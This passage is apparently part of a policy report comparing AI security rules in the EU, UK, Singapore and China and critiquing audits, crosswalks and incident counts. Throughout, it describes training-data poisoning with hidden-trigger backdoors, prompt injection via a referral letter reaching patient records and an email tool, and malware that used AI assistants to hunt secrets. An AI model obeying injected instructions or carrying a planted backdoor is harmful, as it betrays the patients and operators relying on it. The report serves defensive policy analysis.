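The specification then became a European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January. It still has 13 principles in five stages, and the main change was to its formal status. A technical specification needs only the approval of an ETSI committee, but national standards organisations voted to approve EN 304 223, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. Those organisations also adopt European Standards as national standards.

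Neither document is law. Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations, so a company that follows EN 304 223 doesn't gain the AI Act's presumption of compliance. A separate European draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is meant to provide that presumption. EN 304 223 can still become binding through a contract. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to meet the standard, and sue if the supplier had kept no record of its training data.

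### Does the British cybersecurity bill cover AI?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would impose binding duties. Like the EU's NIS2 Directive, it regulates organisations. It covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, along with certain digital services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. A hospital covered by the law would have to manage the security of any AI system it relies on, as with its other systems. Developing models would not by itself bring a company under the law, but providing a service that counts as cloud computing might.

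Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give details within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Digital service providers, data centres and IT managers would also have to warn affected customers. The reporting duty would also cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately disrupting the service. This should include a poisoned model, as it should under NIS2.

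Ministers at first resisted mentioning AI in the bill. In a Commons committee in February 2026, a minister called the bill "technology-agnostic" and argued that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). In July, members of the House of Lords complained of an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*).

As the minister said, a general duty to report incidents can cover a poisoned model. But the duty applies to the organisation that uses the model, which often can't inspect the training data. It may not apply to the developer, who has access to that data.

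The government changed its position in October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI said the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. If reporting became a duty, a company that found false records before release might have to report them, which EU law probably doesn't require.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules made under an act) will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. It seems necessary to have some powers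 over foreign companies if British hospitals use American models, but the objection to broad discretion is reasonable while the detailed rules have not been written.

The bill was still not law in late November. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December. Compliance Hub (2026) expected most of the bill's practical effects to begin only around 2028. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting and legal powers to access models among the gaps in Britain's AI rules.

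### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore also chose a separate, voluntary document arranged by life-cycle stage. Its Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* and a companion guide of suggested practical measures in October 2024, three months before the British Code. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both in its references.

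The stages are planning and design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance, and end of life. Singapore asks the owners of AI systems to start with a risk assessment and then choose measures that suit the system, such as checking the sources of training data, protecting the development environment and watching inputs and outputs for signs of attack. The British Code has a fixed set of "shall" provisions for everyone who claims to follow it, while Singapore leaves more to the owner's judgement. A small clinic might find Singapore's approach easier, but a customer would learn less from a supplier's claim to have followed the guidelines.

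In October 2025 the agency published a draft addendum on AI agents for public comment. Under the draft, owners map an agent's workflow, including its tools, memory and the outside data it reads, and trace where untrusted input could travel. For the hospital's chatbot, the map would show a path from a stranger's referral letter to the patient records, and perhaps onward to an email tool. The owner could then block that path or require a person's approval before the chatbot sends anything. This is more specific than the British rule on permissions because mapping can reveal the risk of combining permissions that may each look harmless.

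### China's rules on training data

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, set binding rules for generative AI offered to the public. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and privacy, and try to improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data. Inspectors can ask where the data came from. The measures don't apply to a model that a hospital uses only internally, but would apply to a chatbot it offered to patients.

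The measures also forbid providers from generating content that undermines state power or national unity, and require them to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how to assess a service. The committee published it in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, but a provider seeking approval has a strong reason to follow it. The 2024 document sets several numerical tests:

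- Before collecting from a source, the provider checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It checks again after collection.
- People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software checks at least 10% of the training set using keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% must pass.

These tests are far more precise than anything in the British Code, but they mostly measure content the state prohibits. They could therefore reject an untampered archive of foreign news for its politics and miss a trigger word followed by random gibberish, which breaks no political rule.

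Sampling would also rarely find a small attack. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 contains on average

4,000 × 250 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01

poisoned documents. The inspectors would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one, and the dataset would still pass if they rejected it. The software would examine about 25 of the 250, but it would be looking for banned content.

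Other parts of the document do protect against attackers. Providers keep records of the data they collect, separate the training environment from the one that serves users, audit their software for vulnerabilities and watch for malicious inputs. The source records can help officials trace banned texts and engineers trace poisoned ones. Content checks might also catch some planted falsehoods, though probably not plausible medical ones.

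China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring, but it creates no specific duty to test models for poisoning. The law's higher penalties matter more than this article. A company that neglects its general security duties, such as preventing data theft or tampering, can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious. The maximum is the same for failing to deal with prohibited content, so companies have reason to spend on censorship as well as security.

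### Poisoned web pages under the three sets of rules

The three countries give a developer that trains on web pages quite different instructions:

| | UK Code | Singapore's guidelines | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | Document the source of public data and how the developer obtained it | Assess the risk, then choose suitable checks on data and suppliers | Use lawful sources, keep collection records and test for prohibited content |
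| Who must act | Developers | Owners of AI systems | Providers of generative AI to the public in China |
| Penalty | None | None | Warnings, correction orders or suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

A developer could follow any of these and still release a model with the 250-document backdoor. The rules differ more in what they require once someone has found it. Under the British Code, a developer that can't remove the threat must tell the operators, who must tell their users, but there is no penalty if they don't. China's Cybersecurity Law requires suppliers that discover a security flaw in their products to fix it, inform users and report it to the authorities, and they can be fined if they don't. A backdoor would probably count as such a flaw, though the developer might have no quick fix except withdrawing the model.

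## What frameworks cover on paper and what fails in practice

A developer can follow the British, Singaporean or Chinese rules and still release a backdoored model, so the attacks that a framework mentions are a poor guide to how well it protects anyone. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the protection itself by auditing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's ALTAI checklist for trustworthy AI, and a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It reports a "compliance-security gap" of 69% for the NIST framework, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. The paper's method can't show that these figures are the share of risks each document leaves unaddressed, which is how the paper presents them.

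### How the audit reached its percentages

Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. For example, they objected that the ICO toolkit suggests mapping how data moves through an organisation but doesn't require it. They recorded 136 concerns, rated how likely and how severe each one was, and sorted them into risk levels. The paper then defines the gap as

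(high-risk + extremely high-risk concerns) ÷ all concerns.

The published percentages don't match the paper's own counts:

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high risk | Share by the formula | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

Elsewhere the paper puts NIST's gap at 56%. The paper describes two ways of assigning risk levels, which might explain some of the differences.

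A more serious problem is that the formula counts only faults, so it measures the share of faults that are serious and ignores whatever the document handles well. A framework with one serious fault and no others would have a gap of 100%, while one with 50 serious faults and 50 minor ones would have a gap of 50%. Measuring coverage would have required checking each document's requirements against a fixed list of attacks.

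Another score is supposed to show how exposed each framework leaves an AI system to attack. ALTAI has the worst result, 0.51. The researchers had divided its concerns by cause into groups of 19, 5 and 4, and squaring each group's share gives the same figure:

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51.

The same calculation reproduces the published scores of 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. The score therefore mostly measures how far the concerns share one cause. A document with a single trivial fault would get 1, the worst possible score.

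### Who judged the documents, and as what

The researchers largely agreed on which passages were concerns, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But this doesn't show that they initially agreed on how serious the concerns were, because they settled differences over those ratings by discussion. Four industry experts then spent about an hour each reviewing some of the concerns and rejected 12. The paper acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and the panel small.

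The paper also concedes that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's rights over their data, and ALTAI covers matters such as fairness and human oversight. The paper argues that many organisations use such documents as security guides anyway. That would be a good reason to test them, but the audit didn't measure how many do. It also assessed each document on its own, although NIST's framework refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for security risks.

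Many of the paper's examples involved no attack on a model. They include a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car and the use of an algorithm to predict British students' exam grades in 2020. More precise security guidance would not obviously have prevented either.

The complaint about vague wording is more useful than the scores, and it also applies to documents meant to provide security. NIST's control on exfiltration and the UK's AI security code both leave organisations to decide how much leakage from a model is too much.

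### Why a mapped control may not work

The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), from the GenAI Security Project at the software security nonprofit OWASP, starts with a list of risks. It links 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, ISO's and the EU AI Act. A hospital that already follows one of these frameworks can look up a risk and find the relevant controls in that framework.

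People may treat a link between a framework and a risk as proof of protection. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version of the crosswalk with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Users can select the frameworks they follow and "score your coverage" in a minute. A summary table gives all 20 frameworks a tick for each of OWASP's three lists of risks. A tick means only that someone found controls in the framework that are relevant to those risks, so a hospital that adopts one of the frameworks cannot assume it is protected.

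A framework can address sensitive-data disclosure on paper and still fail to prevent it. FedRAMP, one of the 20 frameworks, is the US programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. It takes its controls from NIST's SP 800-53. For risks to data, the earlier crosswalk highlights SC-28 (protecting stored data), AU-2 (logging) and the controls on supply chains. Under SC-28, the hospital might encrypt its patients' letters, which would stop a thief from reading a copied drive. But a model that has memorised a letter can still reproduce it for anyone allowed to query the model. Logging would help investigators only if the hospital had chosen to log prompts and answers.

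In another example, the research organisation RAND links both sensitive-data disclosure and model inversion to the protection of API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. The link is reasonable, because someone with a stolen key could query a private model. But protecting keys would not stop a paying customer, who has a valid key, or the attacker in the warfarin study, who needed only the published formula.

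For data poisoning, a comparison by Open Security Architecture is more helpful because it lists the gaps in coverage. It compares NIST SP 800-53 with the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The matrix requires security testing of applications, which the comparison matches to NIST's controls on penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and developer testing. According to the comparison, the matrix also calls for tests for poisoned training data, which the NIST controls don't specifically require. A hospital could therefore run penetration tests and scan all its software without checking its model for a backdoor.

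On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, NIST lists other organisations' crosswalks to its AI framework, but says that a listing doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

Crosswalks also go out of date. The earlier OWASP version included a checklist for complying with the EU AI Act by August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

The project's ready-made attack tests are better evidence than its ticked boxes, because they test the hospital's own system. One set has numerical thresholds, such as 5% for a type of injected instruction. If that is the share of attacks allowed to succeed, the hospital has a pass mark, which NIST and the UK code don't provide. The threshold may be too lenient, though, because at a 5% success rate a persistent attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts.

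### The Coalition for Secure AI's review

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), examines the frameworks from the viewpoint of the people who have to apply them. Its contributors and editors include staff from Google, Amazon, IBM, Anthropic, Cisco and the security company Trend Micro. The table gives some of its conclusions.

| Guidance | Strength | What is missing |
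|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI frameworks | Identify risks and assign responsibility | Practical ways to reduce the risks |
| The US cybersecurity agency's model for "zero trust" (checking every request, even from inside the network) | Helps control access to AI systems | Advice on a model's own behaviour |
| ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US nonprofit MITRE | Describes how attackers work | Countermeasures |
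| OWASP's top ten risks for language models | Gives developers advice they can use at once | Other kinds of AI |

Some of these gaps have begun to close. NIST's overlays will add guidance on individual controls, and MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* uses the attacks in ATLAS to help organisations choose from NIST's existing safeguards.

The review says companies "urgently need AI security products", and several CoSAI members sell them, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But those members would also have to follow the more specific guidance they are requesting, so their request isn't purely self-serving.

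The review is less useful to people whose data is in a model, because CoSAI puts consumer privacy outside its scope. A company could follow its advice and still give little thought to membership inference. One of its examples of AI's expanded "attack surface", Samsung engineers pasting confidential code into ChatGPT, is also an old problem.

CoSAI's case is strongest on what to do after an attack. When malware infects a computer, the security team can disconnect the machine and restore a clean copy. If a chatbot starts revealing patients' details, CoSAI advises limiting access to it, filtering its answers and saving the prompts for investigators. The team must then find out which decisions the model influenced. For the poisoned triage model, the team would have to review every patient with chest pain who took the rare drug, which it could do only if it had identified the trigger.

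### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular around the world, researchers at the security company Wiz looked for DeepSeek computers that anyone could reach over the internet. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An outsider could have run commands on the database as well as read it. After Wiz warned DeepSeek, the company quickly closed the database. Wiz published its findings on 29 January. It isn't publicly known whether anyone else copied the data first.

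The intruder would have obtained private conversations and keys that might open other systems. The same exposure could happen in big data analytics, because DeepSeek was using an analytics database, ClickHouse, which runs fast queries on very large datasets. A password and a firewall would have kept strangers out.

Existing rules fully cover the exposure of private chats in an open database. SP 800-53 requires access controls even in its baseline for low-risk systems. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security for Europeans' personal data, and an open database of private chats clearly fails that standard. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to prevent data leaks.

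AI made the exposed data more sensitive, since people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box. But DeepSeek could have prevented the exposure without knowing anything about attacks on models, and a new AI framework would have added little protection.

An article contributed by a business partner of The Hacker News argues nearly the opposite, that companies followed the main security frameworks and were breached anyway because the frameworks weren't built for AI. It cites no evidence that the victims had complied. Two of its main examples are attacks on the software supply chain, which also happen to software unrelated to AI. In one, attackers tampered with Ultralytics, a popular AI library, so that it secretly mined cryptocurrency. In the other, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, stole 2,349 passwords and keys. The Nx malware also used AI assistants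 on victims' computers to search for secrets, which was new. The remaining example, flaws that let attackers extract users' data from ChatGPT's memory, fits the argument better.

The article also says that 23.77 million secrets, such as passwords and keys, leaked "through AI systems" in 2024. That figure appears to be the security company GitGuardian's count of secrets newly exposed in public code on GitHub, which includes all kinds of software, not just AI systems.

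### What the incident counts measure

The largest recent count comes from OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident records for one-quarter.

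The practitioner vote and the incident records ranked two risks very differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on the records alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records, though a chatbot can give a false answer without any attacker. Sensitive-data disclosure ranked high on both measures and finished second.

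OWASP argues that prompt injection is rare in the records because companies work hard to stop it. This may be partly true, but the same argument could be made about any risk with a low count. It would be more convincing with figures on blocked attempts, or evidence that attacks succeed more often on products without defences.

The way the project sorted the records could also have affected its counts. EchoLeak used prompt injection to disclose sensitive data. If the classifiers sorted such cases by result rather than method, prompt injection would look rarer than it was. Poisoning could be undercounted in the same way, because a poisoned model that gives false medical advice might appear under misinformation.

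Vulnerability databases also count flaws rather than attacks, so even a perfectly sorted list couldn't show how often each type of attack happens. EchoLeak has a record although Microsoft knew of no affected customer, and a flaw that criminals had used 10,000 times would still have only one record.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also has some stake in the results, because several security companies sponsor it and its co-chair, Steve Wilson, works for another. However, it published a finding that weakens the case for the risk it ranks first.

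Other sources also suggest that most publicly recorded incidents are ordinary failures. In Lee and colleagues' sample, AI had meaningfully changed the risk in five of the 17 data-security incidents (29%). These incidents all came from news reports rather than a random sample, and even a random sample of 17 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 56%.

The 2025 threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covered a much larger set of 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. About 77% were denial-of-service attacks, and phishing was the most common way for intruders to get in. Much of the report's discussion of AI concerns criminals using it to write more convincing messages, not attacks on models. Many of the organisations attacked may not have had a model worth attacking, so the report can't show how often AI systems are attacked.

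These sources support the rough conclusion that most publicly known security failures, including many at AI companies, involve weaknesses that older rules already address. They don't justify a specific percentage.

### Attacks that nobody records

Attacks on models are easy to miss because extraction can look like ordinary use and a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. CoSAI points out that conventional security monitoring watches network traffic and the operating system, whereas investigating a prompt injection requires the prompts. A company that doesn't keep them may have nothing to investigate, but stored prompts can be exposed, as happened with DeepSeek's open logs.

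A company that does notice an attack can often fix an online service quietly, and many laws require a report only after serious harm or disruption. If the company reports the attack, the form may have no category for poisoning.

Published vulnerabilities may overstate the share of flaws that are specific to AI, even if records of real attacks understate it. Finding a new way to trick a famous chatbot brings researchers publicity and helps security companies sell products, while a misconfigured database at a small firm attracts little attention.

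Small differences in the public count could hide large differences in reality. Suppose a register contains 1,000 incidents, 20 of which were attacks on models. If victims notice and report half of all conventional incidents but only 5% of attacks on models, the true numbers are

- conventional incidents: 980 ÷ 0.5 = 1,960
- attacks on models: 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400.

Attacks on models would then make up about 17% of all incidents, although they make up only 2% of the register. The two shares would match if all types of incident were reported at the same rate. The rates in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

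Independent investigators could start to measure how many attacks go unreported by examining saved prompts and training data from a random sample of organisations. If they found 20 attacks and the organisations had reported only one of them, the reporting rate would be around 5%. The investigators would still miss membership inference that looked like normal use and any backdoor whose trigger they didn't know.
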